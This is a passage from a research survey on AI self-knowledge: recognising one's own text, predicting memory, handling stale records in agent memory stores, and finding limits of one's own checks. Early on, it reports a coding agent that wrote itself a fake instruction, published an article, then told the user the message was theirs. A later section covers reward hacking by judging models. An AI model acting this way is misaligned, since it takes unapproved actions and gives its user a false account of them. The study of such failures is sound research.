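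So these models turn the label into an internal state that several kinds of answer draw on, rather than just looking back at the label when somebody asks. But that state depends on the label, regardless of who wrote the text. A model that did perfectly on this test would therefore accept as its own anything that somebody had put under its name.

(The results also bear on a suggestion by Ranjan and colleagues. Llama 4 has the most weights of their six models but uses only a fraction of them for each token, and it did no better than smaller models, so they suspect that the number in use is what counts. Across the 25 models of Li and colleagues, recognition rose somewhat with the total number of weights, a correlation of 0.42, and hardly at all with the number in use, at 0.09.)

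Labels showing who wrote a message can be wrong in practice. Dwyer, in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Anthropic's programming agent to find the worst errors in a draft article. It found five typos, then wrote itself a message saying that they were intentional and that it should publish the article, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "no that was your message!" Young, on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same agent, while monitoring training runs by itself, sometimes wrote messages with headings that attributed them to a human, then acted on them. In a case like that, the model wrote the label too, so relying on the label leads to the wrong answer about who wrote the message.

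As Dwyer argued in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), attributing a message to the wrong speaker is a different error from making up facts. It's hard to tell from outside whether the model or the harness caused it. If the harness labeled the agent's message as the user's, the model may have read the transcript correctly, but if the label was correct, the model misread it.

### Without helpful labels

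If the labels are missing or unhelpful, a model has little else to go on. A standard transformer computes its activations from the text so far, so the activations for "Odo" as the abbot's name are the same whether the model wrote the word or somebody else inserted it at the same place in the same text. The model therefore has no direct counterpart to the trace of one's own thinking that Johnson and Raye describe in people.

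A model can still compare the text with what it would have written. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models from 2023 and 2024 read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model's predictions had lower entropy, meaning it was more certain of the next token, when it read its own writing. If the effect came from one model's prose being more predictable, all five should have been most certain on that model's answers. The assistant-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B showed the effect even without chat formatting around the text, but the version without that training did not.

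This is a kind of sensitivity to authorship that doesn't depend on a label. But it would be the same for a passage the model could have written but didn't. It is also a property of the model's predictions, and the model may not be able to report it.

To test reports separately, G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then say whether somebody else had written the beginning of the answer. When the question was "Think of a food", for example, they sometimes started the answer with "haggis", and the model usually reported the insertion. They suggest that the model selects a topic while processing the question and later compares the answer with that topic. To test this, they replaced the activations stored for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", without changing the text. The model then mostly stopped reporting the inserted "haggis". When the model had chosen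 another food itself, the same replacement could make it say that somebody else had started the answer.

A simpler reading of the replacement is that it changed the question. An answer about pizza doesn't fit "Describe haggis", so any reader might suspect tampering. The result before the replacement is harder to explain that way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". But it may just be an unlikely answer, which an outsider could also guess. Asking another model to judge the same answers would help settle this.

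Newer models can also tell their own turns from inserted ones to some extent, even when both are labelled as the model's. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether text in their earlier turns was theirs. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, never disowned its own text in the main experiment, but it identified 9% to 35% of the inserted passages as not its own, depending on where they were. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of text was 55% to 68%, where chance is 50%. It did better when the question included more explanation or allowed it to reason first.

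Much of this ability seems to be inference from cues that an outsider could also notice. Claude Opus 4.5 was best at recognising its own work in transcripts of programming tasks and close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues also found that some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited stray formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers.

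A researcher could easily turn the word-pair task into a test without labels by rewriting the conversation after the model has filled in its words, so that every pair looks as if it had been complete from the start. Models would probably still beat chance, because the words they choose are close associates of the first word. In the original experiment, models rated their own pairs an average of 12.8 points more related than the supplied ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. But another model could use the same cue, so it would have to take the test as a control.

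### Predicting what one will remember

A *judgment of learning* is a prediction, made while studying something, of how likely one is to remember it later. People base these predictions partly on relatedness, expecting to remember related words better than unrelated ones.

Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, compared people's judgments with those of three OpenAI models. The materials were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Before each came a sentence that fitted it, about Bill's alcoholism, or one that didn't, about Bill's golf. The experiment went like this:

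1. Each of 78 people read 22 pairs and rated the memorability of the second sentence from 1 to 10.
2. They then saw 44 garden-path sentences, half of them new, and said which ones they had read before.
3. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o rated the same kind of pairs, 100 times each.
4. Huff and Ulakci tested how well each set of ratings predicted which sentences people recognised.

People's ratings predicted their memory, with a slope of 0.17 after fitting sentences and 0.10 after unfitting ones. The models' slopes were between 0.01 and 0.05, and none was reliably above zero. Huff and Ulakci concluded that this item-by-item monitoring is uniquely human.

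The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the people predicted their own memory while the models were scored on predicting someone else's. Liu and colleagues describe the models as predicting their own future memory, but no model took a memory test. People also know which sentences they skimmed and which made them laugh, which a model can't learn from the sentences alone. The fair comparison would be with one person predicting another's memory. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval for GPT-4o after fitting sentences of −0.16 to 0.25, which includes the human slope.

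All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the result holds for newer models or those from other developers. The nearest later result, from *To Words and Beyond* (2026), concerns single words. Models' ratings of how memorable a word is had essentially no correlation with how well people remembered it. But after fine-tuning, the models' predictions explained 53% to 59% of the variation between words, compared with 28% for a simple predictor based on a word's frequency and its numbers of meanings and synonyms. Models can therefore learn what people tend to remember, but this is knowledge about people's memory rather than the models' own.

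To test a model's judgments of learning properly, a researcher would have to ask it to predict its own recall of material it sometimes gets wrong. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) used such material. Models studied pairs, such as a person and a place, and then had to tell them from rearranged versions. With the list fixed at 32 pairs, the models recognised fewer pairs correctly when each item appeared in more of them.

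A researcher could extend that experiment by asking the model, before the test, how likely it is to recognise each pair. Counting how often each name appears would predict some of the errors, so the model's predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on that count. If they were, and if another model couldn't predict the errors as well, an agent could use such predictions to decide which facts to save outside the conversation before it loses track of them.

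## What an agent knows about its external memory store

A fact saved outside the conversation survives when the harness shortens old messages, but the agent still has to find it later and notice if it has stopped being true. Most memory systems find records by similarity search. A small model called an encoder turns every record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the harness fetches the records with the highest cosine similarity:

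cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Here q and r are the lists for the question and the record. The formula doesn't account for whether the record is still true. The question "What should I pack for Saturday's hike?" closely resembles the record "The user is going on a hike on Saturday", but has less in common with "My sister is visiting, so I can't make it after all". If the harness fetches only a few records, the calendar agent can get the plan without the cancellation.

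*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search returns outdated facts. The test stored every version of 468 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the question asked for the current value, an outdated version came first 53% of the time. "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about Sagan's present team about equally well, so their order is close to random.

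Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but this did not reliably help the models that read the results. GLM-4.6, from 2025, went from 61% to 68% correct, and Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, fell from 56% to 33%. The old version was still among the five results, and the models couldn't see the dates. Once each record showed its year, both models got about 95% right.

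Murshed also compared two ways of running the store that returned the same first result for all 468 questions. Qwen2.5 answered 98% correctly when the store had removed the old versions and 33% when they remained lower in the results. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran a similar comparison. They gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Swapping one irrelevant statement for an outdated one reduced Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6% and Qwen3 14B's from 100% to 87.8%. Many of the outdated statements were true in the real world and the updates were invented (for instance, that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models may have answered from what they learned in training.

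A system can delete or mark the old record when a new one arrives, but it must recognise that the two concern the same fact and then use the mark. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid in Murshed's test. But its default search doesn't use the marks, so the current version came first only 35% of the time. When Murshed made the search put valid facts first, that rose to 83%. Another method, ERASE, prompts a model to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored facts nearest to a new one. When Qwen2.5 14B made the decisions, it sometimes deleted facts about people the new record didn't mention.

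Cancellations are harder to handle than replacements. *TEPA* (2026) reports that on facts with plainly stated updates, simply using the latest record scored 89%, as high as a much more elaborate method. But someone who cancels a hike by saying "I can't make it" doesn't supply a new value to replace the old one. When Mullick and Tüzün had a program fetch only the newest record for each attribute, it found none of the 26 cancelled plans that mattered for their questions.

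### Two judgments before a search

Mullick and Tüzün use the term *coverage judgment* for an agent's assessment, before any search, of whether its external store covers the topic. This is the counterpart of the human *feeling of knowing*.

They add an *obligation judgment*, a judgment of whether the store holds something the agent must not use. The calendar agent's store still covers Saturday's hike after Wednesday's cancellation, so an agent with a perfect feeling of knowing would search confidently, find the plan and recommend boots. If it also judged that the store held a cancelled plan, it would have a reason to look for the cancellation.

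Each question and store together get one of three labels:

- PRESENT: the store has a usable answer and nothing relevant that the agent must keep out of it.
- PN, for "present-negative": the store has relevant content that would make the answer wrong.
- ABSENT: the store has neither.

A record can fall under PN because a newer value has *superseded* it, the user has *retracted* it, or its date has passed and it has *expired*. The label also depends on what the user wants to know. If the user used to prefer moderate hikes and now prefers hard ones, the old preference belongs in an answer about how the user's taste has changed but must stay out of one about next weekend.

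The models in the experiment had to judge from a summary, without seeing any records. The summary gave the number of records in each state and listed attribute names, such as "hiking_preference", without their values. One store's summary showed 377 active records, 197 superseded, 1 retracted and 49 expired. By default, the summary named the attributes that had superseded content but only counted retracted and expired records. If a user cancelled a hike, a count would therefore change from 0 to 1, but the summary would not show what the user had cancelled.

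### One question, three stores

The wording of a test question can reveal its answer. Mullick and Tüzün found that a simple classifier that saw only the wording of their earlier questions predicted the PN label with an AUROC of 0.80 on one set and 0.92 on another. The questions about outdated records were worded differently from the rest.

The test uses 148 questions, each put to three versions of the same memory store that differ in a single attribute. One question is "What should I expect during my next Brazil Carnival trip?"

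| | Trip is on | Trip is cancelled | No such trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted records in the store | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Records in the trip's category | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| Category lists "trip_plan" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Superseded names listed | None | None | None |
| Right label | PRESENT | PN | ABSENT |

A model that ignores the summary must give all three versions the same score. Each score then appears once among the 148 PN items and twice among the 296 others, so the two groups have identical score distributions. The input-only baseline therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, which is chance, however the questions are worded.

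A model can still do well by matching words between the question and the summary. To see how far such matching goes, Mullick and Tüzün built a *name lookup*, which takes the highest cosine similarity between the question and any name on the superseded list. The lookup uses a small encoder and no generative language model. They compared it with five models. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from 2025 and the other three from 2026, but stronger models have come out since.

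| Reader of the summary | AUROC, default summary | AUROC, all states named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | not run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The lookup does very well when names are available. In the 88 cases with superseded records, it scored the PN version of the question higher than the PRESENT version 82 times and tied the other 6 times. In the 60 cases with retracted or expired records, it always tied because the default summary lists no name for those records. Counting ties as half, the result across all 148 cases is (82 + 66/2) / 148 = 0.78. On the superseded cases alone, none of the five models was reliably better than the lookup.

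The stronger models do better because they use the counts. Mullick and Tüzün moved the extra "1" from the version with the cancelled trip to one of the other versions, leaving the names unchanged. Luna, Sol and Opus then wrongly chose the version with the extra "1", and their scores on retracted and expired records fell by 0.28 to 0.33. The two older models' scores barely changed, so they had probably been relying only on names.

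Reading counts this way is fairly simple. The lookup's within-question score rose to 0.89, about level with the three stronger models, when given one extra number, the share of inactive records in the category it guesses for the question. The models still led by 0.05 to 0.06 in comparisons across different questions. The counts are also unusually helpful in this test, because in 26 of the 30 cancellation cases the category had no other retracted record. If the user had already cancelled a dozen trips, a count of 13 would be weak evidence about Carnival.

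Two of the language models, Luna and Sol, clearly outperform the lookup when the lists are long. The lists in the main test had 2.6 names on average. Mullick and Tüzün padded them to 60 names, more than any of the stores they tested would write, and looked at the superseded cases again. The lookup's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74, presumably because a longer list is more likely to include an irrelevant name that resembles the question. Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07, which left them 0.13 to 0.14 ahead of the lookup. The scores of Opus and the two older models fell along with the lookup's.

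Part of that lead may have come from a simpler cue, list length, since the PN version's list was always one to three names longer than the others. With list length and counts held equal, Sol was still 0.09 ahead. Luna's advantage became uncertain, because it appeared in comparisons across questions but not clearly within them.

The models differed more when some questions allowed old content. The store stayed the same, but the question changed from what a value is now to how it has changed. When told in the prompt that the second question permits old values, Luna, Sol and Opus distinguished the two questions with scores of 0.88 to 0.99, while GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku scored 0.48 and 0.55. A fixed list of cue words did about as well as the best model, so the test mostly shows which models can follow the rule when the question's wording makes clear that it applies.

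### What real stores record

All these summaries came from human-written descriptions of what was true in each invented user's life. A deployed agent would have to rely on whatever its memory system had recorded, and the four systems in the study recorded it badly:

- FR-Bank, which Mullick and Tüzün built in earlier work, marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as stale, when the reference had about 102. It also left an outdated claim marked active after 72% of replacements.
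- Mem0 overwrote old records, so its search results showed when a record had changed but not what it used to contain.
- A-MEM's notes contained 23,186 links to other notes, and in this installation none of them led anywhere.
- Graphiti had no way to express a retraction in the format they used. Of 34 other outdated records, it marked 13 as invalid and never extracted 11 from the conversations at all.

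On a larger set of 661 questions, Mullick and Tüzün replaced the accurate summary with one built from FR-Bank's own marks. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.73 to 0.60, Haiku from 0.82 to 0.71 and the lookup from 0.75 to 0.59. Even their accurate summary missed 22 of the 104 PN cases, because they couldn't match them to stored records. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.52 on these.

This limit doesn't depend on how capable the model is. If two stores produce the same summary, a model that sees only the summary and the question can't tell them apart. For example, cancelling Carnival and cancelling a ski trip can both change the same 0 in the summary to a 1. A better model can make better use of the summary, as Sol did with the long lists, but before any search its information about the store is limited to what the store has recorded and the harness has passed on.

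The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. On 84 questions, six models made coverage judgments with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.71 when they saw only the question. With the summary, all six scored between 0.71 and 0.75. Anyone who wants a calendar agent to be right about what it has on file would therefore do well to look first at how the store saves cancellations.

It isn't yet clear that the judgment itself helps much. Ordinary five-record searches found 54 of the 104 records that the agent needed to be warned about. Adding a step that fetches inactive records under matching attribute names raised this to 85, whether a language model or the name lookup decided when to run the step. Mullick and Tüzün measured only monitoring, and left open whether better judgment leads to better answers.

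### When later evidence invalidates a memory

A store without any marks may still contain evidence that a record is out of date. An agent that sees both messages could work out that the hike is off. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests this ability with 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one false without saying so. It places both messages in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

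In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same thing. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half the change has to spread from one topic to another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario, in separate conversations:

- Does the user still commute by bike?
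- Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The first prompt is a direct question about whether the memory is still valid. The maintenance request is worded as if it were still valid. The commute question mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the model has to apply the change without being reminded of it. The table gives the share of responses that passed.

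| System | Same topic: direct / assumed / unprompted | Spreading change: direct / assumed / unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 0% / 11% | 10% / 0% / 2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 2% / 29% | 9% / 2% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 30% / 71% | 69% / 14% / 55% | 55.2% |
| LightMem | 53% / 1% / 24% | 22% / 1% / 8% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 78% / 32% | 89% / 75% / 43% | 68.0% |

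GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026 and are no longer their developers' newest models. The memory systems LightMem and CUPMem both run on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The low scores on the maintenance request are a little hard to interpret, because a request that begins "since the user rides every day" comes last in the conversation, and a model could reasonably take it as news that the leg has healed.

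For the unprompted questions, LightMem's search found the new evidence in 68% of cases, but it still gave a bad response in 79% of those. The problem began earlier, when the new message arrived. LightMem recalled three records for comparison, and the outdated record was among them in 60.5% of cases, but it judged only 3.3% of those outdated records to need an update.

When a message arrives, Chao and colleagues' CUPMem looks for older records that the message could affect, including ones on other topics, and classifies each as still valid, stale, replaced or uncertain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the model still passed only 32% and 43% of the unprompted questions, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

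One reason may be that a plan can rest on an outdated belief without stating it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, give the example of weekend suggestions that still suit Seattle after the user has moved to Austin. A program that checks the draft's claims one by one misses this if the draft never mentions where the user lives. In their tests, such checkers caught at most 38% of the stale assumptions behind unprompted responses. Sun and He's program instead lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each change. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, this scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for their previous version.

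STALE has no scenarios in which the old memory is still valid, so it can't penalise a system that doubts every memory. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such scenarios in a test where an agent rejoins a team after an absence. An agent that started again with an empty memory rejected all the invalid information but kept none of the valid information. The paper's own method, which compares each saved record with what happened during the absence, kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected more than 98% of the invalid. On a version of STALE's spreading changes adapted to the same setting, the method reached 89% with Gemini 3 Flash but only a little over 50% with Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

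STALE and the matched stores test different parts of the hike problem. Chao and colleagues use STALE to test whether a system can infer from evidence it has already received that a record is out of date, while Mullick and Tüzün use the matched stores to test whether it can tell that such a record exists before retrieving anything. An agent could be excellent at the inference and still recommend boots for the cancelled hike because nothing prompted it to retrieve the cancellation.

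### Records that depend on other records

Agents also save conclusions. The calendar agent might have concluded from the hike on Monday that the user was busy on Saturday, and saved that as a separate record. Deleting the record of the hike leaves the conclusion in place. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of outdated conclusions in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, using invented supply-chain facts. When they corrected the source facts but left the outdated conclusions in memory, the models answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when the outdated conclusions were gone.

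Chae and colleagues show that a system can often save only some of the facts behind a conclusion, rather than saving them all and redoing the conclusion whenever one changes. Suppose the user is busy if there is a hike *or* a dentist's appointment, and both are on the calendar. The appointment alone is enough to make "busy" true, so it is what they call a *certificate*, a set of facts sufficient for the conclusion. If the agent saved only the appointment as its reason, it can ignore the hike being cancelled. If the dentist then cancels too, the agent has to work out the conclusion again from all the relevant facts, including those outside the certificate, such as the hike.

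One study asked GPT-5.6 Luna and a DeepSeek model to note only the records that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these notes covered about half of the true dependencies, but following them still reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. Random notes of the same size and accuracy reached about two thirds. The facts were simple yes-or-no statements with known rules, so the dependencies were much easier to find than they would be in someone's chat history.

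*PACMI*, another system that follows dependencies, avoids that difficulty because Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied the links between records by hand. The system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, against 90% for the best alternative. Most of its advantage came from checking whether a question assumed something outdated. Switching off the part that passes changes along the links raised the number of errors from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

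Their comparison also included a method that let a model rewrite old records in place. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because the earlier values were gone. An agent should ignore a cancelled hike when it writes a packing list, for example, but it needs the record of that hike to answer "What did I call off last week?"

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of a database

"My store contains a cancelled hike" is a second-order claim, but whether it is self-knowledge depends partly on what counts as the self. The store is part of the self if the self is the whole agent, including the harness, but if the self is only the model, the store is an outside object that the model reads about in its input.

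In the matched-store test, the model learns what the store contains from a summary in its input. Anybody who read the summary could make the same judgment, and on short lists a simple lookup does about as well as the models, so the test gives no evidence of privileged access. It does show that the models' judgments depend on the store and not on the wording of the question.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes external memory as turning a problem of recall into one of recognition and retrieval. External memory similarly changes the feeling of knowing, because the agent's cues come from a catalogue that somebody designed rather than from its own memory, as a person's do.

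Still, the arrangement fits Nelson and Narens's framework fairly well. The summary is the meta-level's model of the store, and monitoring happens when the harness updates the counts and names. The language model then reads the result.

A model's own state can also reveal something about its memory. In *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep a running summary of a long task. They asked Qwen2.5 7B what progress its summary showed and what information was still missing, then measured the entropy of its response. The more this entropy fell over a task, the more accurate the final answer tended to be. However, the entropy measures how clear the summary is, not whether it is true. If a summary states firmly that the hike is on Saturday, the model would probably respond confidently even if the hike had been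 cancelled.

In Mullick and Tüzün's test, all the models judged stores that other software had built. A model might have an advantage with records it wrote itself, since it chose the names and decided what to save. A researcher could test this by having two models each build a store from the same conversations, then having each model judge both stores from their summaries. If each did better on its own store, that result would be closer to the results on models predicting their own output.

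An agent's knowledge of its database may be the better kind for the user, because an engineer can check it against the records. But its reliability depends on what the database can hold. If the store can't represent a retraction, the agent could truthfully say "I have no record of a cancellation" about every plan the user called off. It would be more useful for the agent to say that its store doesn't keep cancellations. Searching the records wouldn't reveal this, because the limit comes from the rules for writing them.

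## What it means to identify a limit of one's own checks

An agent that can warn its user "my store doesn't keep cancellations" has identified a limit of its own rules. Claims of this kind vary a lot in how much they tell the user and in how much an agent has to know to make them. Take an invented rule, used here only as an illustration, for an agent that files notes from meetings:

*Store a record if it has a source, a date and no contradicting record.*

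Suppose the rule runs as code. It accepts any source that names a meeting in the calendar, and it treats two records as contradictory if they give different values for the same attribute, such as "launch_date". Here are four claims the agent could make about it:

| Claim | What the agent needs in order to make it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "It may miss errors." | Nothing | No need, since it is always true |
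| "It cannot catch a false statement with a valid source and date." | The text of the rule | Reason from the text |
| "It wrongly accepts about 8% of meeting notes." | Results from the rule in use | Compare a sample of notes with what happened in the meetings |
| "This record passed but should not have." | One verdict, and the facts about one record | Look up both |

"It may miss errors" is true of any rule that has to sort true statements about the world from false ones, so an agent can produce the sentence without having seen the rule. Repeating the sentence consistently doesn't make it more informative. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of themselves were very stable across repeated questions (a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95), but the descriptions fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them.

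### Limits that follow from the text

"It cannot catch a false statement with a valid source and date" is a better claim because it specifies a kind of error. The code checks only three things, so a true record and a false one that agree on all three get the same verdict. The claim is slightly too strong as worded, since the rule does reject a false statement that contradicts a record already in the store.

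That exception points to a worse fault, which is that the rule keeps whichever record came first, even if it is wrong. If the agent mishears a remark and files "launch on 3 May", the rule will reject the correct date when it arrives, because that date contradicts the stored record.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar fault in a checker for mathematics. A model gave *a* = 2 as the answer to a problem whose full answer was *a* = 0 and *a* = 2. The checker substituted 2, found that it worked, and passed the answer. Substitution tests only the proposed values, so it can't reveal a missing one, however careful the test.

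Pointing out faults like these helps the user, but it is no evidence that an agent knows anything about itself, because anyone with the text of the rule could work them out. The model in the agent may not even be able to find them if the harness runs the rule without putting its text in the prompt.

Logic has an example of a system that derives a limit of its own. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). Such a system T can, however, prove the conditional "if T proves that T is consistent, then T is inconsistent", or □¬□⊥ → □⊥, where □ means "T proves" and ⊥ is a contradiction. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, an online textbook, derives it in five lines from Löb's theorem, by which T proves a sentence A whenever it proves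 "if T proves A, then A". When A is a contradiction, "if T proves A, then A" amounts to "T proves no contradiction", so if T proves that, it proves the contradiction too. The conditional is a true statement about T, but T proves it without monitoring anything, using the same kind of steps as a proof about prime numbers. Gödel's theorem is also only about what one formal system can derive, and mathematicians can often establish the system's consistency by other means, so it doesn't limit what a language model could find out about its checks.

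### Limits that need results

"It wrongly accepts about 8% of meeting notes" could mean several things. Suppose 1,000 notes arrive, 100 of them false, and the rule accepts 80 of the false ones and 820 of the true ones. The 80 wrongly accepted notes are 8% of all notes, 80% of the false notes, and 8.9% of the 900 stored records. The 8% also depends on how often people write false notes. If only 50 notes in 1,000 were false, the same rule would wrongly accept about 4%, and neither the 8% nor the 4% can be worked out by reading the text.

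More thought wouldn't reveal the error rate of stored notes either. If two offices had notes with the same wording, sources and dates, but every note was true in one office and 8% were false in the other, an estimate made from the notes alone would be the same for both. It would therefore be wrong by at least four percentage points for at least one office. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses this argument to prove a corresponding result for any estimate of calibration error made without knowing which answers were right, however capable the model.

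Wang describes this as self-evaluation providing "exactly zero information", but that overstates the proof, which concerns only the worst case. An agent that knows how often meeting notes are usually wrong might guess quite well, though an outsider with the same general knowledge could make the same guess. To get a better estimate, somebody has to compare the notes with the meetings. If 8 of 100 checked notes were wrongly accepted, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. With 80 of 1,000, it is probably between 6.5% and 10%.

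"This record passed but should not have" is the easiest of the four claims to settle, because it combines a verdict in the log with a fact about one meeting. But it may show very little knowledge of the rule. If the user has just complained "we never agreed to that", the agent only has to look up whether the record is in the store. The claim is more interesting when the agent makes it about a record that the rule hasn't checked yet.

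### Planting flaws

Advance claims can be turned into a test:

1. Write pairs of records, one sound and one with a known flaw.
2. Show the system each record and ask how likely its schema is to accept it.
3. Run the schema on each record, using a fresh copy of the store every time so that earlier records don't affect later ones.
4. Give an outside model the same rule text and the same records, and ask it for the same predictions.
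5. Among the flawed records, compare how well each set of predictions separates those that passed from those that didn't.

The researcher wrote the flaws, so nobody has to find out afterwards which acceptances were wrong. Some of the flaws have to be ones that the rule catches, because otherwise a system that always predicts "accept" would get a perfect score. For the meeting rule, a reasonable set might be:

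| Planted flaw | Verdict of the code |
|---|---|
| No date | Reject |
| Launch date differs from the stored one | Reject |
| Misheard launch date, and the store has no other | Accept |
| Source is a real meeting that never discussed the launch | Accept |
| Wrong date under "release_date", while the store has the right one under "launch_date" | Accept |

A system asked whether its rule will accept a record can easily judge the record instead, predicting "reject" whenever it detects a flaw. A system that did this perfectly would predict "accept" for every sound meeting record and "reject" for every flawed one. Its AUROC among the flawed records would be 0.5, because it would make the same prediction for those its rule accepts as for those its rule rejects.

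Suppose instead that the code passes 120 of 200 flawed records and rejects 80. The system predicts "accept" for 108 of the 120 and for 16 of the 80, so its AUROC is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. If the outside model also gets 0.85, the test has measured reading comprehension. This result is likely when the rule is explicit, since both models can read the rule and apply it to each record.

A record like "release_date" could separate them. The rule's text mentions contradicting records, and most readers would think two dates for one launch contradict each other. Only somebody who has looked at the code or watched it run would know that the rule compares attributes by name. An agent whose log includes a few such cases could therefore predict better than an outsider. But the outsider should get the log too, because Blandfort and Pawar found that another model could make better use of such a log than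 the model it described.

An agent could also run its rule on a few planted records instead of making predictions. That would spoil the experiment, but users should want the agent to do it. *Not Self-Decidable*, the study of a credit agent's checks, concludes that a system has to learn the scope of its checks by running them, because asking a model again only repeats its mistakes.

The 8% figure still has to come from a sample of real notes, because the researcher decides how many flaws to plant in the test and what kind.

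### When nobody can read the rule

Suppose that instead of running the code, the harness asks a language model, "Is this record reliable enough to store?" Anyone can read the question, but the standard the model applies is implicit in its weights.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, condensed from a real case, of a judging model applying a different standard from the written criterion it was given. An assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. It clearly hadn't, but the judging model passed it on the grounds that it had revealed no secrets.

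Different models also turn the same text into different checks. In the same study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from early 2026, checked programming agents' work against written criteria. On whether the agent had done the task, their accuracies were 86.4% and 86.0% (averaged over met and unmet criteria). On criteria about tool use, GPT-5.4 got 89.7% and Sonnet 72.1%. Someone who had read only the criteria couldn't have predicted that difference, so there is more for a model to know about itself here than with the explicit rule.

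The planted-flaw test needs to change so that each check runs many times, because the same model may accept a record on one run and reject it on the next. The acceptance rate then becomes the target for the prediction. If the check accepts a flawed note 14 times out of 20, the right prediction is about 70%. The predictions also have to come from separate conversations, as in Park and colleagues' trivia test.

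The word "wrongly" also makes the prediction "My check would wrongly accept this record" hard to get right for a single record, unless the model has more time or information for the prediction than for the check. Suppose a note has an impossible date, and the check is the same model reading the same note. If the model detects the error when making the prediction, the check will probably detect it too and reject the note. If the model misses the error, it has no basis for calling the acceptance wrong. A researcher can avoid this problem by revealing the flaw and asking, "The meeting agreed on 10 May, but this note has 3 May. Would your check accept the note if nobody had pointed this out?"

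Research on how such checks fail suggests which flaws to plant. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted cases in which a judging model gave credit that three other models judged undeserved. In some cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In others, it treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. For meeting notes, similar errors could include accepting a decision with no named decision-maker, assuming an approval that nobody recorded, or taking "discussed" for "agreed".

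GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. An outside model could therefore do well at predicting which *kinds* of flaw a check will miss just by knowing how judging models generally fail. It would have more trouble with how often. (The similarity may be partly due to the method, because an error that all three of the other models shared would not have counted as an error.)

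For the same reason, the outside model needs more than the rule text. A fair comparison would also train it on examples of the check's past verdicts, as Binder and colleagues did with the outside models in their experiments. The most informative records are those on which the two models disagree, as with the factual questions that Ashuach and colleagues used.

### The regress argument

Some people would say that this whole exercise is hopeless for an implicit schema. Their argument has three premises:

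1. To find a fault in a standard, a system has to judge that standard's verdicts by another standard.
2. A language model's other standards come from the same source, its training.
3. Standards from the same source share their faults.

So a language model can't find the faults in its own standards.

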